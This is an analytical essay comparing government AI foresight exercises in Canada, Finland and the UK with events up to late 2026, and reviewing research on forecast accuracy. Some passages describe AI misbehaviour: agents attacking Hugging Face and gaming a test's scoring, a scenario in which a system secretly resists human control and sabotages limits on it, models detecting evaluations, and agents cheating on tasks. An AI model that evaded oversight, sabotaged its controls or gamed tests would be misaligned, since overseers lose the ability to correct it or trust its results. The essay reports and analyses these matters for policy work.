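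Policy Horizons described a world in which it is "almost impossible to know what is fake or real" and dated it to 2027, which is still a year away. Anyone can now make a convincing fake video cheaply, and many viewers cannot recognise one. But courts, newspapers and election officials still establish facts that most people accept, so the full description has not come true. Policy Horizons was right about the direction of change, and its 2027 date was a more useful warning than the distant dates in many other exercises.

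Respondents expected people to lose track of the truth three years before AI became pervasive, which is odd because Policy Horizons lists more powerful generative AI as one of the main reasons this could happen. Respondents rated each disruption separately, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers.

No disruption on the list was about AI systems acting against the wishes of the people running them. Policy Horizons came closest when it warned, in one sentence, that AI could exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but it did not say whether a person would be directing the AI. The analysts picked out eight disruptions they thought the respondents had underrated, including world war and the failure of antibiotics, but none was about AI.

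### What a single ranking hides

The Finnish researchers asked how useful a technology could be, while the Canadian analysts asked mainly what might go wrong. The Finns were better at identifying the technical route. The Canadians gave dates and saw more of the risks, but they wrote after the release of ChatGPT, when listing AI took little foresight.

Neither ranking shows how much respondents disagreed. A disruption in the Canadian survey would average 3 out of 5 for likelihood if all 500 respondents gave it a 3, or if half gave it a 1 and half a 5, but a government should treat those results very differently. Averaging also pulls dates towards the middle. Respondents could choose anything from one year to more than ten, but the average for every disruption fell between three and nine.

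Experts in the Finnish workshops could not agree on one future for food. Some expected local production with robots preparing meals, and others expected fully automated farms in the countryside. Linturi and colleagues chose local production because it differed more from present practice. Every technology's score for food depended on that choice, but the disagreement does not show in the totals.

Several items on a list can also depend on one development. In the 2018 edition, driverless vehicles, environment scanning and real-time 3D modelling each got 20 points for passenger transport and 20 for logistics, largely because driverless vehicles need the other two technologies. Without those points, their totals would fall from 670, 651 and 540 to 470, 371 and 300, all below the technology in tenth place. Three of the top ten places therefore relied heavily on the success of driverless vehicles.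 In 2013 the same problem had worked against AI, because the researchers had divided it among so many entries.

Policy Horizons tried to deal with this by asking which disruptions would make others more likely. It found six closely linked disruptions, including AI, the loss of truth and cyberattacks, and warned that together they could create a "perfect storm". This was the most useful part of the exercise for anyone planning for AI. But Policy Horizons concluded that the links made the six disruptions even more probable, which does not follow if respondents had already taken the links into account.

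Suppose two disruptions each have a 30% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If a single cause always brings about both or neither, the chance of both is 30%. Such links give a government reason to prepare for several crises at once, but they do not by themselves make any one crisis more likely.

### Whether the lists changed anything

A parliamentary committee had ordered Finland's list, which gave it a direct route to legislators. The Parliament of Finland's Committee for the Future (2014) included the new foresight model in its submission on the country's future, which also urged investment in emerging technologies. The second edition, *Societal transformation 2018–2037* (Linturi and Kuusi, 2019), listed 200 professions of the future and set out to identify 100 legislative objectives that would make the technologies easier to adopt.

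Linturi and colleagues say that Helsinki used the report in its city planning and that experts cited it in many parliamentary hearings. Vähämäki and an adviser to the committee co-wrote that account, so they knew the work well but were not neutral judges of it. Linturi and colleagues do not identify a law or budget that changed because of the list. Finland launched its national AI programme in 2017, before neural networks reached first place on the list.

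The project's clearest result was more foresight work. The European Commission started its own version in 2017, as Vähämäki had hoped, and Finland's gene technology board prompted the committee to update its work on genetic engineering. These reports may have helped officials, but the project mainly led to similar projects, so its influence on policy was limited.

There is even less evidence that the Canadian list influenced policy. Policy Horizons had a steering committee of deputy ministers, the most senior civil servants. It gave departments questions for testing their plans but did not ask them to report what they had changed. Canada's proposed AI law dated from 2022, two years before the survey, and lapsed in January 2025 without a final vote. The government announced C$2.4 billion for AI in April 2024, but no public evidence connects the money with the ranking.

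Policy Horizons Canada has since given AI its own project, involving several departments. *Foresight on AI* (2025) offers ten insights into how the technology might develop and warns that it could move faster than decision makers. *Foresight on AI* (2026) presents four scenarios, "not as predictions" but as tools for questioning assumptions. The federal catalogue lists *Disruptions on the horizon* as an annual series but shows only the 2024 issue. Repeating the survey would let ministers see whether respondents now expect disruption from AI sooner.

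## The United Kingdom's AI 2030 scenarios, 2023 to 2026

The British Government Office for Science has written scenarios about AI twice, in 2023 and in 2026, whereas Canada has published its survey of disruptions only once. The 2023 scenarios are old enough to compare with events, and the 2026 scenarios show where the office changed its mind. Work on the 2023 scenarios began a few months after the release of ChatGPT and had to be quick, because Britain was hosting the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November.

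### From 32 possible futures to five

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) combined expert workshops with general morphological analysis, a technique that the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s for problems with many parts that are hard to measure. An analyst lists the main features of a problem, gives each feature a few possible states, and throws out the combinations that make no sense.

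More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government took part in the workshops and later reviews. The office began with 27 uncertainties, such as the supply of chips and public feeling about AI, and grouped them into five critical uncertainties. For each of the five it described two extreme outcomes that were still plausible for 2030:

| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
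|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and only responds to requests | An early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Ownership and access | Big companies control the models | Start-ups and open-source developers compete with them |
| Safety | Safety measures keep pace with AI | Safety measures fall behind |
| Use | AI is part of daily life and business | People and businesses use AI less |
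| Geopolitics | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources and go separate ways |

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. To reduce that number, the office looked for implausible or contradictory pairs by comparing each outcome with every outcome of the other four uncertainties.

For example, the experts thought that less safe systems went with lower use, because people and businesses would not trust them. If they had therefore ruled out the pair "less safe" and "higher use", they would have removed 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties could still take either value. That would leave 24. The experts also thought that countries would find it hard to cooperate if anyone could obtain the models. Ruling out "open access" with "higher cooperation" would also cover eight combinations, but two of them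 would already be gone, so 18 would remain.

The office's own checks left 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they considered most varied and interesting, and the office turned these into stories:

- In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers combine several narrow systems into autonomous agents, which bring scientific discoveries, accidents and attacks.
- In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a few companies sell reliable, specialised systems that replace workers.
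- In "AI 'Wild West'", many suppliers, some of them in authoritarian states, offer moderately capable tools, and criminals use them for fraud.
- In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a big company launches a system that it calls AGI, and nobody can test everything the system might do.
- In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing.

The office scored each story from 1 to 5. A high access score means that models are open, and a high safety score means that they are safe.

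| 2023 scenario | Capability | Safety | Access | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both scenarios with open models are unsafe, and all three in which a few companies control the models are fairly safe. The experts treated open models as less safe because criminals can misuse them more easily and authorities find them harder to monitor. But an official who relied on the scenarios could have concluded that advanced AI would stay under control as long as big companies kept it to themselves.

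The office deliberately left any mostly benign future out of its five scenarios. It also assumed that the British government would take no new action, so that officials could add their own policies to each scenario and see what changed. Thinks, a research company, discussed the scenarios with 32 members of the public. They put safety first and preferred "AI Disappoints", which avoided the risks in the other four.

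### The risk paper of October 2023

A week before the summit, the government published short versions of the scenarios in *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), an annex to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's discussion paper for attendees, *Frontier AI* (2023). The Government Office for Science wrote the annex with contributions from more than 50 experts.

It expected the most advanced models to keep improving and a few rich companies to keep building them. It expected many of the risks to be larger versions of existing ones, such as disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and biased decisions, so work on present harms would also be good preparation for later ones.

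The experts' estimates for the arrival of AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The office concluded that focusing on AGI might be unproductive, because a model could far exceed people at some tasks, lag behind at others and still be dangerous. This was good advice, because the models of 2026 could prove important theorems but fell short in Epoch AI's trial on ordinary work.

On the largest risk, the office wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" a threat to humanity's existence, though many experts thought it very unlikely. An AI system would have to gain control of important systems, defeat attempts to stop it and avoid being switched off. The annex describes three ways this might come about:

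- A highly autonomous system pursues its goals in a way that harms people.
- One company's model comes to underlie so many important systems that its failure spreads to all of them.
- People gradually hand over control to systems they don't understand and can no longer do without.

The annex is strongest on how AI systems might behave. Its eight categories of future risk include harmful interactions between AI systems and the loss of human control over an autonomous model. It also lists abilities that would make a catastrophe more likely, including evading human oversight and cooperating with other capable AI systems. OpenAI's agents did both when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two decades before the 2023 annex, Bill Sharpe had warned the same office about "unwelcome surprises" from interacting agents, but the annex was much more specific about what to look for.

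### The first set against December 2026

The full scenarios include 15 "turning points" for 2025, events that could have led to one future or another. The office never expected all of them to happen, because they belong to different scenarios, but readers can use them to check its reasoning as well as its outcomes.

| By December 2026 | In the 2023 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Autonomous agents that can work on long tasks | Inside the range, but expected only in the late 2020s |
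| Cheap, capable Chinese models | Inside, for the wrong reason |
| Agents that break into other computers | Inside, but as the work of open-source developers |
| A leading company losing control of its own agents | Outside, except as a fear |
| Fast technical progress with slow adoption by businesses | Inside, for the wrong reason |
| A sharp fall in AI shares | Inside, for the wrong reason |
| Limited cooperation between the United States and China | Inside |

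#### Capability

AI had reached the upper half of the office's range by December 2026, with four years still to go. The lowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", was already out of date. In it, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with complex reasoning and high-quality video. Models could do both by the end of 2025, and developers will still know how to build such models in 2030.

The Government Office for Science was less successful at anticipating where progress would come from. In its scenario "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a breakthrough in model design in 2025 ends worries that scaling has reached its limits. The office itself wrote in 2026 that the largest recent gains had come from further training after a model's initial training, including training it to reason before it answers. This further training worked on models that still used the existing transformer design.

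Two of the five scenarios also depend on narrow systems. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a shortage of data centres in 2025 leads developers to build specialised models that need less computing power. In reality, the big companies built more data centres and kept making general models. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

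#### Open models

One turning point in "AI 'Wild West'" came true almost as written. In the scenario, companies from authoritarian states begin selling capable, low-priced AI around the world in 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it had trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent, and China has since led in open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt.

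The office had expected authoritarian states to catch up by using data from surveillance and public services. DeepSeek instead relied on efficient training, while the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips. The "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scenario partly matches this, because a chip shortage leads open-source researchers to do more with fewer chips. But the shortage in the scenario results from a conflict that disrupts a manufacturer, whereas China's resulted from deliberate American policy.

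The UK government reported in 2023 that most of the experts consulted did not expect open models to catch up with the leading companies. They were right that a gap would remain, but by June 2026 the Government Office for Science put it at only about three months. Actual access was therefore somewhere in the middle of the scale, whereas every 2023 scenario had put it at one end, with a score of 1 or 5.

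#### Safety

"Unpredictable Advanced AI" describes agents that pursue their goals regardless of the damage they cause. They pirate software and take over other people's data and computing power. OpenAI's agents behaved in much the same way during a security test in July 2026. The agents in the scenario, however, came from open-source developers, who had released them with few safeguards, rather than from a leading AI company.

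The 2023 set had no scenario in which a company that keeps its models closed loses control of them. "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" comes nearest. In it, researchers fear that the system could get around its safeguards, and evaluators cannot tell whether it behaves well only because it detects that they are testing it. The office still gave the scenario a 4 for safety. The testing problem soon arose in reality. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised when it was being tested.

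Ownership proved a poor guide to how well a model behaves. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, though both are closed models from large companies. Closed ownership does let a company hold a model back, which is an advantage the experts had in mind. OpenAI did so in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

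#### Use

More than a billion people now use AI, although its developers have not solved these safety problems. The experts had expected distrust to limit use, but many users evidently find the models useful enough to accept the risk, or don't know about it. The pair used above to illustrate the method, less safe systems with higher use, is therefore close to what happened. A general weakness of consistency checks is that they remove outcomes that experts find hard to believe at the time.

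British companies have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. According to the Government Office for Science, only about one firm in four used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. The office's "AI Disappoints" scenario was realistic about slow adoption, but not about AI itself. In it, companies hold back because the technology is unreliable, their data are badly organised and their staff lack the skills. The last two obstacles can persist even when the technology improves quickly.

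The same scenario has an "AI bust" in 2025, when errors force developers to delay important products and investors flee. Shares did fall sharply, but in autumn 2026, during some of the fastest technical progress on record. Investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether American politics would slow the construction of data centres, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). A minister guided by the scenario might have taken the fall as evidence that AI itself was failing.

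Mass unemployment has not arrived. In 2026 the office found that hiring had slowed more for junior jobs and for work that AI can do, but it found little firm evidence that AI was the cause. The scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce" is set in 2030, so it could still be right about jobs, even though it was wrong about narrow systems.

#### Geopolitics

No 2023 scenario scored above 3 for cooperation, and actual cooperation has stayed within that range. The United States and Britain declined to sign a joint declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and the United States has kept tightening its controls on chips. But it has also agreed with China on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), so cooperation has not fallen to the lowest score on the scale.

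Each of the five scenarios contains something that happened, but none resembles December 2026 as a whole. The office had warned that the real future would probably have elements of every scenario. The combination matters for policy, because a government that expects dangerous agents to come from unknown open-source developers will prepare to track downloads and prosecute users. If such agents can also come from a leading company's own tests, the government needs inspectors inside the company before any product goes on sale.

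### The revision of June 2026

The Government Office for Science published its new set of scenarios on 15 June 2026. It produced them with the science department and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It kept the method and most of the critical uncertainties but rewrote all the evidence and stories.

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
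|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability scores are not comparable with those of 2023, because a 1 now stands for AI in 2030 that is much better than the AI of June 2026. The scores also group the scenarios into three paths: progress slows down, continues or speeds up dramatically. (The narrative gives "Slow Burn" a 3 for access, as in the table, but an annex gives it a 2.)

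Job displacement became a sixth critical uncertainty, separate from AI use. This was a clear improvement, because AI can spread widely without replacing many people. In "Augmented Growth", most workers keep their jobs and direct teams of agents. In "Transformation Economy", AI is equally capable, but companies use it to replace staff, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. The old scale would have made it hard to tell these two futures apart.

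The office renamed "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn" because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint outright. Even if progress slows, companies can find new uses for the models they have. The new name better fits a future in which AI writes nearly all computer code but few organisations trust it to work alone.

"Augmented Growth" is the first favourable scenario, which the office added to balance risks and opportunities. Wages rise, unemployment stays stable, and developers make great progress on safety after some dangerous incidents. Officials can use it to ask what would have to go right. However, it fits poorly with the rule that the scenarios leave out any action by the British government, because the "Five Eyes" countries, which include Britain, agree on international safety standards.

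The most important change was to the scenario with the most advanced AI. The office combined "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" and "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into "Take-Off", cut the safety score from 4 to 1 and dropped the link between closed models and safety. In the new scenario, leading American companies, in partnership with their government, have a system that has secretly learned to resist human control. It sabotages work that might limit its freedom, and its operators dismiss the warnings because they are racing against China.

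A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By then the office had corrected the main fault of its first set of scenarios, although the real agents' aims seem to have been less sinister. Investigators from METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Merging the two scenarios also left the set without one that combined very capable AI with low use. Among the first five, only "Unpredictable Advanced AI" had done so. In the new set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that strong AI and low adoption could coexist if laws, costs or habits get in the way, but none of its new scenarios describes this. In December 2026 Britain looked more like the missing scenario than like "Take-Off", so officials planning for productivity or tax revenue would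 benefit from writing that scenario themselves.

### The new lower bound and the mathematics of autumn 2026

Officials who stress-test a policy need to know the minimum that AI will probably be able to do. According to "Slow Burn", AI in 2030 will support many scientific advances but remain "limited at producing novel insights". The description of the lowest capability score is stricter, stating that AI systems "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs".

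In mathematics this was out of date within four months. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over an error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a foundation of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model found the central algorithm with no human input. In November mathematicians working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

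The office could reply that mathematics is a special case. The office distinguishes "verifiable domains", where a computer can check whether an answer is right, from work that requires judgement, and it expects AI to outperform experts in verifiable domains even in the "Slow Burn" scenario. Developers can train a model on millions of problems if they can mark the answers automatically, which they can't do for diplomacy or social policy.

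This reply is partly convincing, but the office's text counts against it. "Slow Burn" gives software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as examples of verifiable domains. Mathematics is added only in the two middle-path scenarios, where progress continues at its present rate. By the office's classification, AI had therefore already passed the lower bound in mathematics. The mathematical results also go beyond fast searching. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. Among the 300 most-discussed, only a fifth of AI's results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

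The first warning came before publication, in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane. It may have been too late by then to rewrite the scenarios fully, but the office could still have changed one sentence.

The rest of the lower bound has held up better. In "Slow Burn", AI also struggles with open-ended tasks and doesn't retain what it learns on the job. The trial at Epoch AI supports the first point, as does METR's finding that none of the evaluations models designed for it were useful. The office could fix the scenario by limiting the claim about insight to fields where answers can't be checked automatically. Until it does, a research funder that tests its plans against "Slow Burn" will be assuming that mathematicians have weaker tools in 2030 than they had in 2026.

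### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

The Government Office for Science chose not to estimate how likely its scenarios were. Like Singapore's planners, it argues that scenarios are for uncertainty that more data or calculation cannot remove. It adds that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, since the world could move from one to another. The UK government had given further reasons in 2023, saying that numerical forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technical progress, may draw on too narrow a group of experts, and can miss influences such as law, culture and public acceptance.

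The decision not to give probabilities was right for whole scenarios. Each scenario specifies outcomes for six uncertainties. If each outcome had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all six would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The outcomes are linked, so the true figure could be higher, but a scenario this detailed will always be improbable. A minister who saw "2%" beside "Take-Off" might wrongly conclude that very advanced AI had only a 2% chance. Journalists might also have treated any number as an official prediction, as they did with the same office's 2006 paper on robot rights.

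The argument is much weaker for the three paths of technical progress. By 2030 progress will have slowed, continued or sped up, and the office could have asked its experts how likely they thought each was. Other forecasters have published such estimates. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gives chances of between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029.

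These forecasts disagree, and both may be wrong. But officials could learn from them that serious people do not treat "Take-Off" as a remote possibility. They could also learn that the scenario may be too slow, since AI surpasses experts in it only from 2029. A range of answers from the office's own experts, with their reasons, would have been more informative than no answer and would not have implied false precision.

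The office still makes judgements of likelihood in words. It writes that AI will "likely operate even more autonomously" by 2030 and expects a few companies to go on dominating the market. If its experts can make these judgements, they can also say whether a slowdown is more likely than an acceleration.

### Publication and use

The full version of the first set is dated January 2024 on its cover, but the government did not publish it until 28 April 2025, when it added the document to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's page for the summit paper. The short versions had been public since October 2023, but the scores, the full method and the turning points for 2025 did not become public until the full version came out, almost four months into 2025.

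The Government Office for Science reports that departments have widely used the scenarios to test policies and explore the effects of AI, and that the scenarios are "in regular demand". It does not name a policy that changed as a result. Thirteen departments and other government bodies joined the workshops for the second set of scenarios, which suggests interest but is weaker evidence that the scenarios influenced policy.

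The best-documented user of the new scenarios is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted them. It assumed AI would be highly capable, and asked how well the health and care system could use it and whether Britain would build its own systems or depend on foreign suppliers. It kept "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", and extended each further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to refine the scenarios.

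This is how the office hoped departments would work, and it produced questions that a hospital manager could recognise. But by dropping "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", the department in effect decided that it did not need to plan for a slowdown in AI. That may well be correct, but the scenarios came without probabilities, so if another department made the opposite choice, neither would have an official estimate to check its decision against.

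The 2023 risk paper also had an attentive audience. The day after it came out, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The institute grew out of a task force that the government had set up months earlier, so the paper supported a decision ministers were already making. At the summit, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration recognising the risks of frontier AI, but American and British officials had been negotiating with AI companies about those risks since the spring.

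## Which methods anticipated AI and which did not

The table shows how the seven governments' published exercises performed on the five tests. The British row covers the scans and reviews of 2002 to 2017 as well as the later AI scenarios.

| | Noticed AI | Technical route | Timing | Consequences | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes in 1987, no in 2010, yes again from 2015 | Learning from data, by 2019 | More than five years too late on conversation | Nothing on agents that attack computers | None traced for AI |
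| United Kingdom | Yes, but under other names in 2010 and 2012 | Wrong on language in 2010, right by 2016 | Too early in 2006, a little late in 2023 | Good on interacting agents, wrong on who would lose control of them | Research funding, health planning |
| United States | In the main reports, by name only from 2017 | No | Too cautious | Right on rivalry with China, weak on jobs | None traced |
| Singapore | Yes, from 2012 | Machine learning by 2014, no language models in 2021 | Far too early on cars | Right on professional work, wrong on programming | Driverless vehicles |
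| European Union | Yes | Saw the need for generality in 2001, missed the transformer in 2019 | Too early in 2001, too late in 2019 | Good on privacy and fake media | Research spending, but not the AI Act |
| Finland | In pieces in 2013, in first place in 2018 | Neural networks, in 2018 | No years given | Right on breadth of use, wrong on power and security | None traced for AI |
| Canada | Yes | Not discussed | Somewhat late | Good on fake media, little on loss of control | None traced |

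All seven governments had noticed AI by 2018, so the first test barely distinguishes them. None clearly got the timing right, and the table shows an effect on decisions only for Britain, Singapore and the European Union. The clearest case is Singapore, where the people who studied driverless vehicles also helped write the policy.

Before about 2010, forecasters mostly expected capable software too early, as when European forecasters expected a talking assistant by 2010, but from 2019 they mostly expected it too late. A government that had learned from the early mistakes to discount bold forecasts would have been badly prepared for the years after 2019. Driverless cars are an exception, because forecasters were still too optimistic about them in the 2010s.

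The seven governments relied on expert surveys, open scans, scenarios and ranked lists. In their published work, none extrapolated a measured trend in AI capabilities or gave a probability that AI would reach a milestone by a given date. The evidence on trend extrapolation and probability forecasts comes from academics and private forecasters.

### What studies of old forecasts have found

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared old forecasts with events to see which of nine attributes were associated with accuracy. The attributes included the field of technology and the type of publication, but only the method and the time span made a significant difference. Forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts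 were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

The researchers counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 2010 about 2020, that means 2017 to 2023. In Japan's 2019 survey, experts expected the technology for natural conversation in 2028, nine years ahead. The same rule gives a window of 2025 to 2030, and ChatGPT's release in 2022 falls outside it. The experts' forecast of an AI secretary by 2027 would probably pass.

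Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that Fye and colleagues found success rates of 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and only 14% for longer ones. The long-range forecasts did badly even though the rule for judging success allows a 20-year forecast to miss by six years and a five-year forecast by only 18 months.

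Carie Mullins, one of the four researchers, had led a larger study for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess, but the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

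Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory got a far more favourable result in their own field. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five publications of 1991 to 2000, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior army scientists rated the statements in their areas of expertise from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Statements about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

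Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as correctly forecast if it existed by 2020, however early it had arrived. Japan's realisation rates ignore timing too. Kott and Perconti also excluded vague statements and did not count technologies that nobody had forecast, though they call such omissions just as serious as false predictions. They would count the American forecast that AI would improve everyday software by 2040 as correct, but Fye and colleagues would not, because the improvement came many years before the range of dates they would accept.

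Forecasts about information technology also did well in an older collection. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of technologists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications were correct. Albright attributes this to the fact that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

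Forecasters of human-level AI had no such trend to extrapolate. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analysed 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation of the predicted dates, a measure of their spread, was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and predictions that had already failed also tended to fall in that range.

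Armstrong and colleagues think experts are bad at predicting AI because they get almost no feedback. A doctor soon learns whether a treatment worked, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years may never find out whether they were right. They also distinguish "grind" (such as making faster chips), which money and effort can reliably deliver, from "insight" (such as proving the Riemann hypothesis), which nobody can schedule.

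Mathematicians working with AI proved that hypothesis in November 2026, after developers had spent years increasing the computing power used in training. So some insights can come from sustained effort, though new ideas such as the transformer were also necessary. An analyst in 2014 still could not have predicted the year of the proof.

All these studies have limits. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from past exercises. One forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that beat people at chess would count. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Researchers seldom had a simple baseline for comparison, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Fye and colleagues did use a random-guess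 baseline, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by it.

### Delphi surveys and ranked lists

A Delphi survey can show what specialists consider possible, but its typical error is in the timing. Japan's 2019 panels, for example, described many of the right abilities but predicted that several would arrive years later than they did.

The best long-range evidence comes from a 1981 Delphi study of mental health care, which Kott and Perconti summarise. It predicted that nine developments would occur by 2011 and that nine others would not, and 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about one time in 20. The result is respectable, but it covers only whether the developments occurred.

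Thomas Scherer reviewed more than 100 books and articles for *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, published by the American think tank fp21, and found that the Delphi method improves forecasts. Other ways of combining a group's opinions work about as well, and most are quicker. The research on Delphi is also old, and it is inconsistent because organisers run the method in so many different ways.

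Ranked lists can show that a technology is useful in many fields if the scoring rewards breadth. The European and Finnish teams used related methods to find technologies and published within about a year of each other, yet AI came 32nd on the European list and neural networks came first on the Finnish one. Only the Finnish team added up a technology's value across many areas of life, and the European team had split AI into several entries. A technology's rank can therefore depend less on what anyone knows about it than on how the organisers divide the entries and what they add up.

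### Open scans and scenarios

Scanning produced some of the best early descriptions of AI, including the British paper on assistants that understand language and the Singaporean card on professional jobs. Evidence from conservation also suggests that scanners can spot issues early. Wintle and colleagues describe a review of the 15 issues conservation scientists picked in 2009. Five had clearly become more important, six had developed moderately, three had not emerged and one had had little effect. One of the five was microplastic pollution, which 77% of the conservation organisations surveyed in 2010 had not heard of.

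Scans typically err by recording a good signal and then losing it among hundreds of others. Scanners also drift towards familiar subjects. To counter this, Wintle and colleagues suggest asking participants whether they have heard of each issue, so that the organisers can drop the well-known ones. This filter could have removed AI in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, because almost everyone had already heard of it. The new models were more general than earlier ones, but a heading such as "artificial intelligence" concealed that difference.

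Even experts in horizon scanning can misjudge AI. In a chapter written before ChatGPT, Wintle and colleagues suggested that computers "may never outperform humans at natural language understanding".

Scenarios are better suited to exploring consequences. They let officials see how a new technology, a foreign rivalry and a weak law might affect one another, which a list of separate items does not show. Scenario writers typically err by leaving out a combination they find implausible, as in the British set of 2023, or by varying everything except the technology, as in the American set of 2021. There is little evidence that scenarios improve foresight. fp21 found that practitioners have shown little interest in testing how accurate their work is, and usually evaluate it by counting publications or asking participants whether they were satisfied.

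### Extrapolating measured trends

Extrapolation can detect how fast something is changing, provided that somebody has measured it for long enough. For AI capability, METR's time horizon allows a test after the fact. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. Suppose an official in April 2025 had started from the 110 minutes of OpenAI's o3 and assumed the same pace for the next 300 days, until about the release of Claude Opus 4.6:

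110 × 2^(300/207) ≈ 300 minutes, or 5 hours

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, more than twice the extrapolated figure. But the extrapolation would still have given the official reason to expect that by early 2026 models could often complete a task that takes a skilled person half a day. None of the seven governments had published a warning that specific.

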